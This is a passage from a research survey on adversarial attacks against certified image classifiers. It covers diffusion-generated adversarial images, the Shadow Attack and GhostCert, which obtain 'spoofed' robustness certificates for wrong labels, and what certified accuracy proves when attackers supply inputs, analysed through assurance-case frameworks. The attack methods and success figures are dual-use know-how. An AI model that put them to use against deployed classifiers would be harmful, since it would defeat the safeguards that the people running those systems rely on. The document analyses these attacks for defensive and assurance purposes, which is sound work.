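Classifiers cannot interpret pictures that are still mostly noise, and Dai and colleagues found that their changes had little effect in the early steps. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called InSUR. At each step, the diffusion model skips ahead to a rough version of the finished picture, and InSUR uses the classifier's output on that version to choose the change. InSUR works from a written instruction without a reference image. It can also produce three-dimensional objects, by choosing changes that mislead the classifier from many camera positions.

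Other methods start from a photograph, and some can start either way. The table lists the main result from each of four studies, measured on the network that the study attacked directly. In the third column, "from noise" means the method used no starting photograph.

| Study | Possible starting points | Network attacked | Reported success rate | Certified defence in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
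| Dai and colleagues | Noise and a class label | ResNet-50, from noise | 99.8% | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Noise, or a photograph | Face classifier trained on attacked images, from noise | 99.1% | None |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | Noise and a text prompt, or a photograph | ResNet-50, from noise | 99.18% | Randomized smoothing |
| Xue and colleagues | A photograph | MobileNet-v2 | 99.5% | None |

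The second row comes from *AdvDiffuser*, in which Chen, Gao and colleagues keep each change smaller than the noise at that step, so that the diffusion model can smooth it over. They report a success rate of 99.1% for their method and 91.1% for the 2018 GAN attack on the same face classifier, which labels faces as male or female. Song and colleagues also reported 91.1%, but after human labellers had rejected some of the images. Chen and colleagues' main text describes no human labellers, so the rates for the two methods may not measure the same thing.

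*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025), in the third row, uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that draws pictures from text. It stops interfering with the generation once the half-finished picture fools the classifier, and starts again if later steps undo the effect. It also averages the direction of change over several steps, which makes the interference less erratic.

*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in the last row, always edits an existing photograph. For each photograph, it retrains part of the diffusion model to produce a version that fools the classifier but stays close to the original. It then adds a little noise to the photograph and uses the altered model to remove it. Adding more noise makes the attack succeed more often but makes the result look less like the original. Images made against MobileNet-v2 also fooled seven other networks 75.3% of the time on average.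 None of the ten defences in the paper's main comparison was certified.

Among these four studies, only Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested a certified defence in their main experiments, and the test was indirect. They generated 2,330 images from noise to fool a plain ResNet-50, then gave them to a classifier with randomized smoothing, which mislabelled 44.98%. The plain network mislabelled 28% of generated images even without an attack. The paper reports no certificates and gives no such baseline for the smoothed classifier, which may well do worse, so the attack could account for much less than 45%. The evidence that diffusion attacks defeat certified classifiers is therefore weaker than the success rates near 100% suggest, although nobody in these studies aimed a diffusion attack directly at a smoothed classifier.

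### Who decides what the picture shows

An edited photograph usually keeps the original's label, but an image generated from scratch has only the label the attacker requested, and the image may not match it. Someone has to check that it does, and this matters most for the images that an attack selects.

Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 20 of 1,000 pictures, and a classifier identifies the digit shown correctly 98% of the time. The classifier will misclassify about 20 of the 980 correct pictures. Its output will also differ from the requested digit on nearly all of the 20 wrong ones, because it usually classifies them correctly. About half of the roughly 40 mismatches are therefore the generator's errors, so a generator that is 98% reliable can produce a set of "adversarial examples" that is only 50% valid. A search may raise or lower that share, depending on whether it is easier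 to mislead the classifier or to change the digit.

People rejected 13.4% and 11.2% of Song and colleagues' images in the two certified tests, but only 1.3% and 0.3% of Poursaeed and colleagues' style-based and noise-based images. The figures for diffusion models are rougher. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three earlier attacks and judged that two of them, SD-NAE and Chen and colleagues' method, gave invalid pictures in nearly half of all cases. The third, Dai and colleagues' method, strongly distorted some pictures, although its inventors had claimed that this would rarely happen. SD-NAE, which alters the encoded text prompt, already used Stable Diffusion, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the other two attacks on it, and this change may partly explain those attacks' failures. Their judgements of the pictures did not come from a panel of independent labellers.

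The success rates in that comparison also look suspicious. An attack should normally work best on the network it was built to fool. ResNet-50, the target, misclassified 55.15% of SD-NAE's images, but MLP-Mixer, a different kind of network, misclassified 61.51%. The figures for the rebuilt version of Chen and colleagues' attack were 31.38% and 45.20%. This is what one would expect if many of the pictures no longer showed the requested class, although the choice of classes also contributed, since it favoured ResNet-50. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates on other networks and on defences mean little until people have removed the corrupted pictures, which applies to their own smoothing result too.

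Using a classifier to judge the pictures saves labour but is partly circular. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the wrong meaning of ImageNet labels that have more than one, such as "drake" and "black widow". Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped every label for which ResNet-50 misclassified a generated picture, which left 466 of 1,000. This filter raised ResNet-50's agreement with the prompt on unattacked pictures from 40% to 72%. A disagreement could mean either that the picture was bad or that ResNet-50 misclassified a good one. The filter therefore also removes classes where ResNet-50 does badly on good pictures, and those may be the easiest ones to attack.

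Automatic measures of image quality also don't show whether a generated image belongs to the class the attacker asked for. They compare pictures with other pictures or with the statistics of a collection, so a realistic cat scores well even if the attacker asked for a car.

All five workers agreed on the label for only about half of Song and colleagues' attack images, though the share varied by dataset. Brown and colleagues' contest required every judge to agree, so roughly half of these images would not have counted under its rule. Some classes also have no sharp boundary, so a prediction can differ from the instruction without clearly being a mistake. InSUR addresses this by using the hierarchy of labels to judge errors at a more general level. Mistaking a terrier for a teapot would then count as an error, but mistaking it for another breed of terrier might not.

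These difficulties are a bigger problem for researchers who want a reliable rate than for attackers, who may need only one picture that works and can check it by eye.

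## Certificates issued for an attacker's input

A system that certifies each image it receives computes the certificate from the model and the image alone, regardless of who made the image or what it shows. An attacker's image can therefore receive a certificate like any other, so the system can't reliably recognise attacks by trusting images with large certified radii and holding back the rest. A spoofed certificate is a mathematically valid certificate for a wrong label on an attacker's input.

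Spoofed certificates, in the sense used here, have correct proofs, so better programming can't remove them. Certifiers can also issue false certificates, for instance because of a software bug that better programming can fix. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a mistake in one published certifier's calculation of Lipschitz constants, which could lead it to approve points that were not robust.

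### What the certificate rules out

If a received image has a certified radius of at least ε, any clean image within ε of it gets the same label. The certificate therefore rules out the possibility that an attacker changed the classifier's answer by editing a natural image by ε or less. It doesn't show that there is a clean image within ε, or that the label is correct.

A constant classifier is an extreme example. If a program labels every image "school bus", no edit can change the label, so every image, including a picture of an ostrich or a screen of static, has an unlimited certified radius.

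### How far apart the two images must be

An attacker who starts from a certified natural image has to travel some distance to get a certificate for a wrong label. Suppose the classifier g gives a clean image x the correct label A, with certified radius r, and gives the attacker's image x′ a wrong label B, with certified radius r′. Let d be the distance between the images, in the norm that both certificates use. Then

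d ≥ r + r′.

To see why, suppose d were smaller than r + r′. Let z be the point a fraction r/(r + r′) of the way along the straight line from x to x′. Its distance from x is dr/(r + r′), which is less than r, so g(z) = A. Its distance from x′ is dr′/(r + r′), which is less than r′, so g(z) = B. The classifier gives z only one label, so this is impossible.

The proof works for any norm and any certification method. If the two certificates come from randomized smoothing and each holds with 99.9% confidence, the bound fails in at most about 0.2% of cases.

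The bound also limits what an attacker can gain from a small edit. It can be rewritten as r′ ≤ d − r, so an attacker who can move x by at most ε can never obtain a spoofed radius as large as ε. A system that demands a radius of ε is safe from these attackers, apart from mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway. To obtain a large spoofed radius without being noticed, an attacker needs a large edit that people will overlook.

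### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for edits that are large in pixel distance but hard for a person to spot. Their Shadow Attack puts no fixed limit on the edit's norm. It searches for an edit that makes the classifier confident in a wrong label while keeping three penalties low. The first penalty grows with the average change in each colour channel, which discourages large shifts in overall colour. The second grows with total variation, the amount by which the edit differs between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours smooth edits over speckled ones. The third grows when a pixel's red, green and blue values change by different amounts. Edits with low penalties look like soft shadows or highlights.

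To spoof a smoothing certificate, the attacker must make the classifier give the same wrong label to nearly all noisy copies of the image, since the radius depends on how strongly those copies agree. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore averaged the classifier's loss over 400 noisy copies and adjusted their change to the image over 300 steps. On CIFAR-10 they tried every wrong label and kept the best result, but on ImageNet they tried only ten of the 999 to save computation. They report that the attack always found an adversarial example when the smoothed classifier had not abstained on the original image. A stricter version, which changed all three colour channels equally, succeeded 98.5% of the time.

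The table gives the mean certified radii.

| Collection | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that spoofed radii are on average larger than natural ones across their models and noise levels. This is true of CIFAR-10, but the two lower ImageNet rows contradict it, and at σ = 0.25 the ImageNet means are nearly equal. Trying more of the wrong labels might have raised the ImageNet figures, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

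A defender could not reliably detect attack images by their smaller radii on ImageNet. Suppose a system with σ = 0.5 rejected every image with a radius below 0.5. If the radii roughly followed normal distributions with the reported standard deviations (0.191 for attack images and 0.217 for natural ones), the system would miss about a quarter of the attack images and reject about three in ten natural ones. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of rule would reject more natural images than attack images. Rejecting unusually large radii instead would probably not work for long, because an attacker could stop the search once the radius looked ordinary.

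Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a defence based on bound propagation, on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, the networks certified an average of 28% to 29% of natural images with the right label, and about 33% of attack images with a wrong label. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that 46% to 50% of attack images received spoofed certificates, but its text gives roughly 15%. Either way, the attack doesn't depend on the random sampling used in smoothing.

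When the search targeted only a wrong label and ignored the certificate, it failed considerably more often to get a spoofed certificate. Requiring a certificate therefore hinders attackers who don't plan for it.

### Certificates from smaller edits

Shadow Attack edits are large. In one ImageNet example, the edit has an ℓ2 norm of 13.28, although the original image's certified radius is only 0.40. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether much smaller edits could also produce spoofed certificates. Their attack, GhostCert, divides the image into regions along natural outlines, estimates which pixels most influence the classifier's answer, and picks the regions that best match those pixels. It then searches for an edit confined to those regions, again averaging over noisy copies. The attacker sets a limit on the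 edit's ℓ2 norm in advance.

Vo and colleagues tested limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For each combination of model and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet images that the defended model classified correctly. They attacked three defences, all based on randomized smoothing: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s, and DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before a larger network classifies the image.

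Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded about 100% of the time when any wrong label would do, and the Shadow Attack about 40%. When the attacker needed one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert succeeded 30% to 100% of the time, depending on the limit, and the Shadow Attack 30% to 65%. Vo and colleagues still judged DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

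The two kinds of attack have different criteria for success. According to an extended version of *Certified but Fooled!* (2025), an attack that isn't aimed at a particular label succeeds whenever the model fails to certify the original label. This includes refusals to answer, so the figure of about 100% may overstate how often the model certified a wrong answer. An attack aimed at a particular label succeeds only if the model certifies that label, so the figure of "over 80%" is stronger evidence of spoofing.

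Abstentions were common in some of these tests. Against the single network at σ = 0.5, the model abstained on 84% of the images used in GhostCert attacks that targeted a particular label when the limit was 2, and on 45% when the limit was 10. The certificate requirement kept those wrong labels from being approved, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working would have succeeded in those cases.

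Vo and colleagues give two examples that are consistent with the separation bound. In the first, the original image has a certified radius of 0.40, the attack image has a spoofed radius of 1.23, and the edit has a norm of 4. The images must be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart, so the two certificates are compatible. In the second, the radii are 0.58 and 1.23, and the edit has a norm of 6, well above the required 1.81. Both attack images are far outside the region covered by the original image's certificate.

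The radius of 1.23 is probably the largest the certifier could prove. According to the extended version, the certifier used 1,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 1,000 receive the same label, the largest radius it can prove is about 2.46σ, which is 1.23 for σ = 0.5. The two examples probably used that noise level, and if so, the network gave the wrong label to every noisy copy. The true stable region around each attack image could be larger than that radius.

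An edit of norm 4 is ten times the size of a certified radius of 0.40, but spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it would change each colour value by less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps. This assumes the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each. GhostCert concentrates its edits in selected regions, so the changes there are larger.

It is less clear than the paper suggests whether people would notice the edits. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images, one made with GhostCert and one with Shadow Attack, and asked which looked more natural. The workers chose the GhostCert image 74% of the time at a limit of 2, 69% at 4, and between 58% and 62% at the higher limits. This supports the claim that GhostCert images look more natural than Shadow Attack images. It doesn't show that people can't see the edits, because the study never compared attack images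 with clean ones.

The selection of regions may also matter less than the method's description implies. In a test on only 20 images with a limit of 10, GhostCert and a version that could change a random half of the pixels each succeeded on 90% of images when any wrong label would do. When the attacker wanted a particular label, GhostCert succeeded on six images (30%) and the random version on one (5%).

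### When there is no starting image

Both attacks start from a natural image and move outside its certified region. An attacker who makes an input from scratch has no such image, so these success rates are weak evidence of how often that attacker would succeed. The spoofing method applies more directly, because it searches for a picture whose noisy copies all receive the same wrong label, and that search doesn't need an original image. An attacker could search over an image generator's latent codes instead of over edits, and reject pictures that no longer show the intended class.

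None of the generator-based studies described earlier reported the size of the radius that certified classifiers gave to the pictures they mislabelled. Such attacks can probably produce large spoofed certificates, but this is an inference. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert found large, wrongly labelled stable regions while trying to keep the picture close to an original, or at least to make the edit hard to see, and an attacker without an original can search more widely.

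The separation bound still applies, but it restricts this attacker very little. A wrongly labelled image with radius r′ must lie at least r + r′ from every image of its true class that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at radius r. On MNIST, suppose that every training image has a certified radius of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and the attacker wants a spoofed radius of 0.1 as well. The attacker must then stay at least 0.2 from the training images of the digit shown. Even the balls of that size around all 60,000 training images would fill at most

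60,000 × 0.4⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁸

of the input space. Most of the remaining space looks like static, so this doesn't measure how easy the search would be. It does show that certificates on known images exclude almost none of the possible places for a spoofed one.

An attacker who edits a photograph has to make the edit more visible to get a larger certified radius. Generating a picture from scratch avoids this tradeoff, because there is no original to compare the picture with and it only has to look right on its own. A fooling image doesn't even have to look right, and any label the model certifies for it is wrong.

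### Is partial protection worth having?

*Position* lists the "paradox of detection without distinction" among the gaps in current certification research. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed out that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean or attacked, because both can be certified. A defender might still treat a missing certificate as a warning.

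But a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues described earlier, about 30% of ordinary images had no certificate at a radius of 0.14. Suppose that one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that none of the attacker's inputs receives a certificate. Out of 100,000 inputs, a system that refuses uncertified inputs would refuse about 30,000 honest ones and 100 attacks, so only about one refusal in 300 would involve an attacker. It may still be sensible to refuse these inputs, but not to treat each refusal as a detected attack.

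Certificates can also help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues designed an attack that uses the certified radius at each step of its search. While the label is still correct, the attacker moves at least as far as the radius, since no smaller step can succeed. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can move back towards the original by up to the radius around the new image and keep the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median edit had a norm of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best attack.

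On ImageNet at the same noise level, the new attack's median was 1.14 and the other's was 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for the other. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the gap between them may come from the new attack failing on harder images. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping both the certificates and the class probabilities secret, because anyone who has the probabilities and the noise level can calculate the radius.

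The separation bound limits the certified radius that these small edits can spoof. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the typical edit was 56% longer than the original image's certified radius, so the spoofed radius could be at most 56% of the original one. A system that accepts any certificate may accept such an image, while one that demands a larger radius may reject it. Demanding a radius large enough to stop GhostCert is harder. Ruling out label changes from edits of norm 4 would take a certified radius of 4, and in the results of Sun and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen to 24% at a radius of 2.

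Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to *Position*, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues had already defended certification at length in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They acknowledge the objection that real attackers need not respect a norm limit. They answer that resistance to small edits is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, because a model whose answer can be changed by an invisible edit is also defenceless against attackers with more freedom. They add that a proof ends the cycle in which each new defence falls to a stronger attack, at least for the edits it covers. They also argue that robustness can make the larger system safer, and that accuracy and certified robustness do not conflict in theory if differently labelled inputs are far enough apart.

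*Position* is right about what can be inferred from a certificate alone. The point is logical, so no larger radius or better certifier will change it, and the two spoofing attacks show that it matters in practice. Checking certificates can still be useful. If a fixed classifier must abstain whenever the certificate is too small, the rule can only remove answers, so it never adds a wrong one. If attackers can make only small edits, the rule also removes every wrong answer that such an edit caused. This supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that certification has practical value, but certification is still a minimal requirement rather than a sufficient one, and the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost in making the classifier certifiable.

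The rule can do harm if people relax another safeguard because of it. Suppose a website publishes certified images automatically and sends only the rest to human reviewers, who would have seen every image if there were no certificates. An attacker who can obtain a spoofed certificate then avoids the one check that might have caught the wrong label.

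## The premise about origin that a security claim needs

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% at ε. Its developers may want to conclude that an attacker can cause errors on at most 30% of inputs. That conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. Each input that reaches the model is a natural input changed by at most ε.
2. The natural input came from the same source as the test set, and the attacker did not choose it.
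3. The change does not alter the correct answer.
4. The system runs the model that the developers certified.

The first two together make up the provenance premise. The certificates are not evidence for any of the four.

### How the bound follows

Let D be the distribution of natural inputs x and their correct labels y. The certified accuracy CA(ε) is the probability that a random pair from D satisfies both f(x) = y and r(x) ≥ ε, where r(x) is the certified radius at x.

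Now suppose the model receives an input x̃. By premise 1, x̃ = x + δ for some natural input x and some change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. By premise 2, x and its label y are a random draw from D. So with probability CA(ε), the classifier labels x correctly and the certificate at x extends at least as far as x̃. In that case f(x̃) = f(x) = y. By premise 3, y is also the correct label for x̃, so the answer is right. Errors can occur only in the remaining cases, which gives

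P(error) ≤ 1 − CA(ε).

Premise 4 ensures that f is the same function throughout. Developers can only estimate CA(ε) from a finite test set, so they should use a lower confidence limit instead of the raw percentage.

The bound holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and chooses δ after seeing x, because the certificate covers every change up to ε. But the attacker must have no influence over which x comes up. The claim is therefore worst-case over edits but only average-case over starting images. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about the robustness scores that most defence papers report, which are expectations over the data distribution, not worst-case guarantees.

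### What fails without each premise

Two classifiers can behave identically within ε of every natural input and both have a certified accuracy of 70%. Suppose that on all other recognisable pictures, one is always right and the other always wrong. An attacker who can submit any recognisable picture will succeed every time against the second. Developers can't tell from the certified accuracy which of the two they have, so without premise 1 it doesn't rule out an attacker success rate of 100%.

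Very simple edits can break premise 1. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits and gave the altered digits to a network that had so far withstood many attempts to break it with ℓ∞ edits of up to 0.3. The digits stayed readable, so premise 3 held, but it took a median of only six tries to find an error.

Premise 1 also has to use the same norm as the certificate. *Position* includes a theorem for converting a radius from one norm to another. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ edits only up to 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, which is two thirds of one brightness step. This certificate doesn't support a security claim about an attacker who can change every value by 8 steps.

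If premise 2 doesn't hold, an attacker can succeed without editing anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered natural input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. If the attacker has to use whatever input comes up, the 30% bound still applies. But if the attacker can try ten natural inputs and submit one that the classifier gets wrong, the chance of finding an error can be as high as 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

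People without special knowledge of machine learning have done this for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected Twitter posts by people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some photographs showed ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, with little or no staging. The users didn't edit the photographs, so premise 1 held with ε = 0, but they had chosen what to photograph.

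Higher accuracy doesn't solve this problem unless it reaches 100% on every input the attacker can choose. Gilmer and colleagues cite a synthetic dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model's test error was below 10⁻⁸.

Premise 3 fails if ε is too large. If an edit within the certified radius turns a picture of a 4 into a picture of a 9, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will still answer 4. To avoid this, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) limits the radius according to the gap between classes, so that every point in a ball can safely take the label of its centre.

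Ordinary maintenance can make premise 4 false. Developers may retrain the network, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or change how the system resizes pictures. With randomized smoothing, they may also lower the noise level or, to save time, run the base classifier on its own. The old certificates don't cover the altered systems.

### Near a natural input, or made from one

Premise 1 has two readings. On the location reading, x̃ satisfies the premise if some possible natural input lies within ε of x̃. On the history reading, x̃ satisfies the premise only if it was actually produced by changing a natural input by at most ε.

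If the system's ordinary source could have produced exactly the same picture as a realistic generated image of a school bus, that image is a possible natural input. Its distance from itself is zero, so it satisfies the location reading for every ε, even if an attacker chose it because the classifier mislabels it. The location reading excludes only inputs that are more than ε from anything the source could produce, such as static.

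The location reading is too weak for the derivation. The 70% is a probability over random draws from D, so x has to be such a draw. Suppose the source can produce 1,000 equally likely pictures, and the classifier correctly labels and certifies 700 of them. On the history reading, the attacker has to work with a random picture, and at least 70% of the time no edit within ε will succeed. On the location reading, the attacker can choose any of the 1,000 pictures. If the classifier mislabels even one of the 300 it didn't both correctly label and certify, the attacker can submit that picture and succeed every time.

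Computing a certificate after deployment doesn't fix this. If the generated picture is the only natural input within ε, the certificate shows only that the picture gets the same label as itself.

The derivation needs slightly less than the history reading. It would work for any stream of inputs in which each one could be paired with a random draw from D at most ε away, even if nobody had produced the input from that draw. An image generator that reproduced D perfectly would meet this condition if nobody selected among its pictures. But attackers do select, and they adapt their selection to the model. The only good reason to expect an attacker's inputs to meet the condition is that something about how inputs arise prevents the attacker from choosing them, so the history reading is what matters in practice for a security claim.

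The distinction is easy to miss because research experiments automatically satisfy the history reading. The researcher takes a test image with a known label, then edits it or computes a certificate around it. *Position* notes that many academic papers assume perfect knowledge of the true class in this way, and that a deployed system lacks this knowledge. *Position* also makes the guarantee conditional on knowing that the attacker stays within ε, which corresponds to premise 1. That condition doesn't limit which natural inputs the attacker may start from, so premise 2 has to be stated separately.

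An innocent user and an attacker could submit identical files, so evidence for the history reading has to come from outside the picture, such as control over the camera or a signature made when the camera recorded it.

### Writing down the expected inputs

Safety engineers can already make premise 2 explicit with an operational profile, a probability distribution that describes the inputs a system will receive in use. Dong and colleagues combine such a profile with evidence about robustness to estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel a random input. They aim to connect evidence about small regions around individual inputs to safety claims about a whole system, such as an underwater vehicle. They also suggest monitoring the main quantities while the system is in use, so engineers can update the estimate when conditions change.

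Stating the profile is better than leaving the source of inputs unstated, because a reviewer can question it, but this approach works best for accidental failures. Dong and colleagues argue that proving a system never fails is neither necessary nor realistic, since every practical application has an acceptable level of risk. That is reasonable if a failure that occurs once in a million random inputs will also occur about once in a million uses. But an attacker who finds the failure can make it occur on every use, and the profile doesn't estimate how often that will happen.

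### When some inputs are made from scratch

Many systems receive both honest inputs and attacks, so their developers can't claim that the provenance premise holds for everything. A weaker claim allows for exceptions. Let ρ be the fraction of received inputs made from scratch, and suppose the rest satisfy all four premises. Before classification, the system applies some check that accepts a share β of the inputs made from scratch and rejects the others. Count a rejection as no error, and assume the worst about every attack that the check accepts. Then

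P(error) ≤ (1 − ρ)(1 − CA) + ρβ.

The first term is the earlier bound, weighted by the share of inputs it applies to. The second is the probability that an input is made from scratch and gets past the check. If attackers can edit photographs by more than ε or choose natural inputs, ρ and β have to include those inputs too, because the first term doesn't cover them.

With CA = 0.70, ρ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the bound is

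0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.297 + 0.0005 = 0.2975.

This is slightly lower than the 30% for a system with no such attacks, because the check accepts only 5% of the inputs made from scratch, while up to 30% of the other inputs may end in errors. The average is not a good measure of security here. Without the check, β would be 1 and the attacker's possible success rate would rise from 5% to 100%, but the bound would rise only to 30.7%.

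Even with the check, each input made from scratch may have a 5% chance of success. An attacker who makes 20 independent tries would then have up to a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers should therefore report β separately from the overall error rate, along with how many tries an attacker gets, and should measure β against attackers who know how the check works and design their inputs to pass it.

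The bound also measures errors as a share of all received inputs, including those the check rejects. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 20% of the other inputs. The system then accepts 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.0005 = 79.25% of everything it receives, and errors could make up 0.2975/0.7925, or about 37.5%, of the accepted inputs. If refusals themselves cause harm, the developers need to add that harm separately.

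Researchers have used the same kind of weighted average to choose between models. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a model trained to resist small edits beat an undefended model overall only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Those attackers could make only small edits, so the threshold doesn't apply to inputs made from scratch.

### A published bound for inputs outside the intended scope

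*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a close precedent for the mixed-stream bound. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that the component misses a stop sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 99.99%. If the component is never used outside its intended scope, its developers can show this by testing it on 100,000 images of stop signs, provided that it misses fewer than 149.

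Kläs and colleagues state the assumption about scope openly and then say that in most real applications it is not justifiable. A car may cross the border into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. They therefore replace the assumption with a probability p that the component is operating outside its scope. Since nobody can test all the inputs out there in a representative way, they assume that the component always fails on them. If q is the failure probability within the scope, the total is at most

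q(1 − p) + p.

This has the same form as the mixed-stream bound with β = 1. With p = 0.0005, developers must demonstrate a failure rate within the scope of at most about 0.0015, instead of 0.002. If p were above 0.002, no test result could meet the target.

In their example, Kläs and colleagues estimate p from past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. They note that statistics alone are usually not enough and that experts have to contribute deliberately pessimistic estimates. This procedure is sensible for border crossings, because a classifier's poor handling of French signs doesn't make crossings more common. But attackers can send more of the inputs that a classifier handles badly. A low ρ measured last year may only show that nobody had yet found an input worth sending, so developers need a reason why attackers can't raise it.

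### An assumption, a sub-claim or an open doubt

An assurance case can treat the premise about where inputs come from as an assumption, a claim with its own evidence, or an unresolved doubt. The choice affects whether the main claim counts as established.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw assurance cases as diagrams. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines a goal as a claim, a strategy as an explanation of how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution as a reference to evidence. It defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Engineers can attach an assumption to a goal or a strategy, and it applies to the whole argument below that point. The main claim holds only if the assumption is true.

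Engineers could record the premise during the scoping stage that begins the process in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). In this stage, they use a description of the system's operating environment to set the top-level safety claim and its context. If that description also covered who can supply inputs to the model, along with conditions like weather and lighting, engineers could judge whether the premise is plausible.

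Assurance 2.0, another method for building these cases, has stricter rules for doubts. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses "defeater" for a statement that calls part of the case into question. A defeater that nobody has investigated is a doubt. Each claim in the case counts as true, false or unsupported, and a claim normally counts as true only if everything below it does.

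| How the case treats the premise | Status of the premise | Can the main claim count as true? |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption with a written justification | True | Yes |
| A claim with adequate evidence | True | Yes |
| A claim with nothing below it | Unsupported | No |
| A claim with an open doubt against it | Unsupported | No |
| A claim with evidence, and a doubt that the engineers accept as a small remaining risk | True | Yes |

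The first and third rows can both describe developers who have no evidence about where inputs come from. In the first row, however, someone has labelled the premise an assumption and written a justification that reviewers accept. That justification needs particular scrutiny in a security claim, because an attacker may be able to make the premise false. Without evidence about the origin of inputs, an open doubt describes the developers' position more accurately.

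Certified accuracy can't serve as the missing evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure of this is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. Let C be the provenance premise and E the finding that certified accuracy is 70%. The developers compute that figure from the model and the test set before deployment, so it is equally likely whether or not attackers will later make inputs from scratch. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a claim that rests on such evidence stays unsupported.

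The GSN standard also allows challenges to any part of an argument, but it leaves the effect on the rest of the argument to expert judgement. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against challenging valid evidence when the fault is in how the evidence is used. For example, a reviewer who raises spoofed certificates should challenge the step from the certification results to the security claim, because spoofed certificates don't show that the results themselves are wrong.

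### An example fragment

A hypothetical shop uses a camera and a classifier to sort returned goods. The classifier's label determines the refund, so a dishonest customer has a reason to fool it. The developers draft the following argument, using GSN elements and a defeater from Assurance 2.0.

| Element | Statement | Direct support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Attackers can cause errors on at most 30% of the photographs that the sorter receives. | S1 |
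| Strategy S1 | Argument from certified accuracy and its four premises | G2 to G6 |
| Goal G2 | The classifier has a certified accuracy of at least 70% at ε. | Certification results for the test photographs |
| Goal G3 | Each photograph that reaches the classifier differs by at most ε from what the camera recorded. | Security tests of the link from camera to classifier |
| Goal G4 | The items in front of the camera come from the same source as the test items, and no attacker chose them. | None |
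| Goal G5 | A change of at most ε does not alter an item's correct label. | Inspectors' labels for edited photographs |
| Goal G6 | The sorter runs the certified model with the certified settings. | Comparison of the installed files with the certified files |
| Defeater D1, against G4 | A customer can build an item that the classifier mislabels and send it in. | None yet |

G3 and G4 together state the provenance premise on the history reading. The developers may have excellent evidence for G3, since a well-protected camera link can stop outsiders from altering photographs. But D1 doesn't depend on altering photographs, because the customer only has to put a misleading object in front of the camera, which records it accurately.

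Even if the evidence for G2, G3, G5 and G6 is sound, G4 is unsupported, both because it has no evidence and because D1 is open. S1 needs all five goals, so G1 is unsupported too. More tests of the camera link or a higher certified accuracy would not change this.

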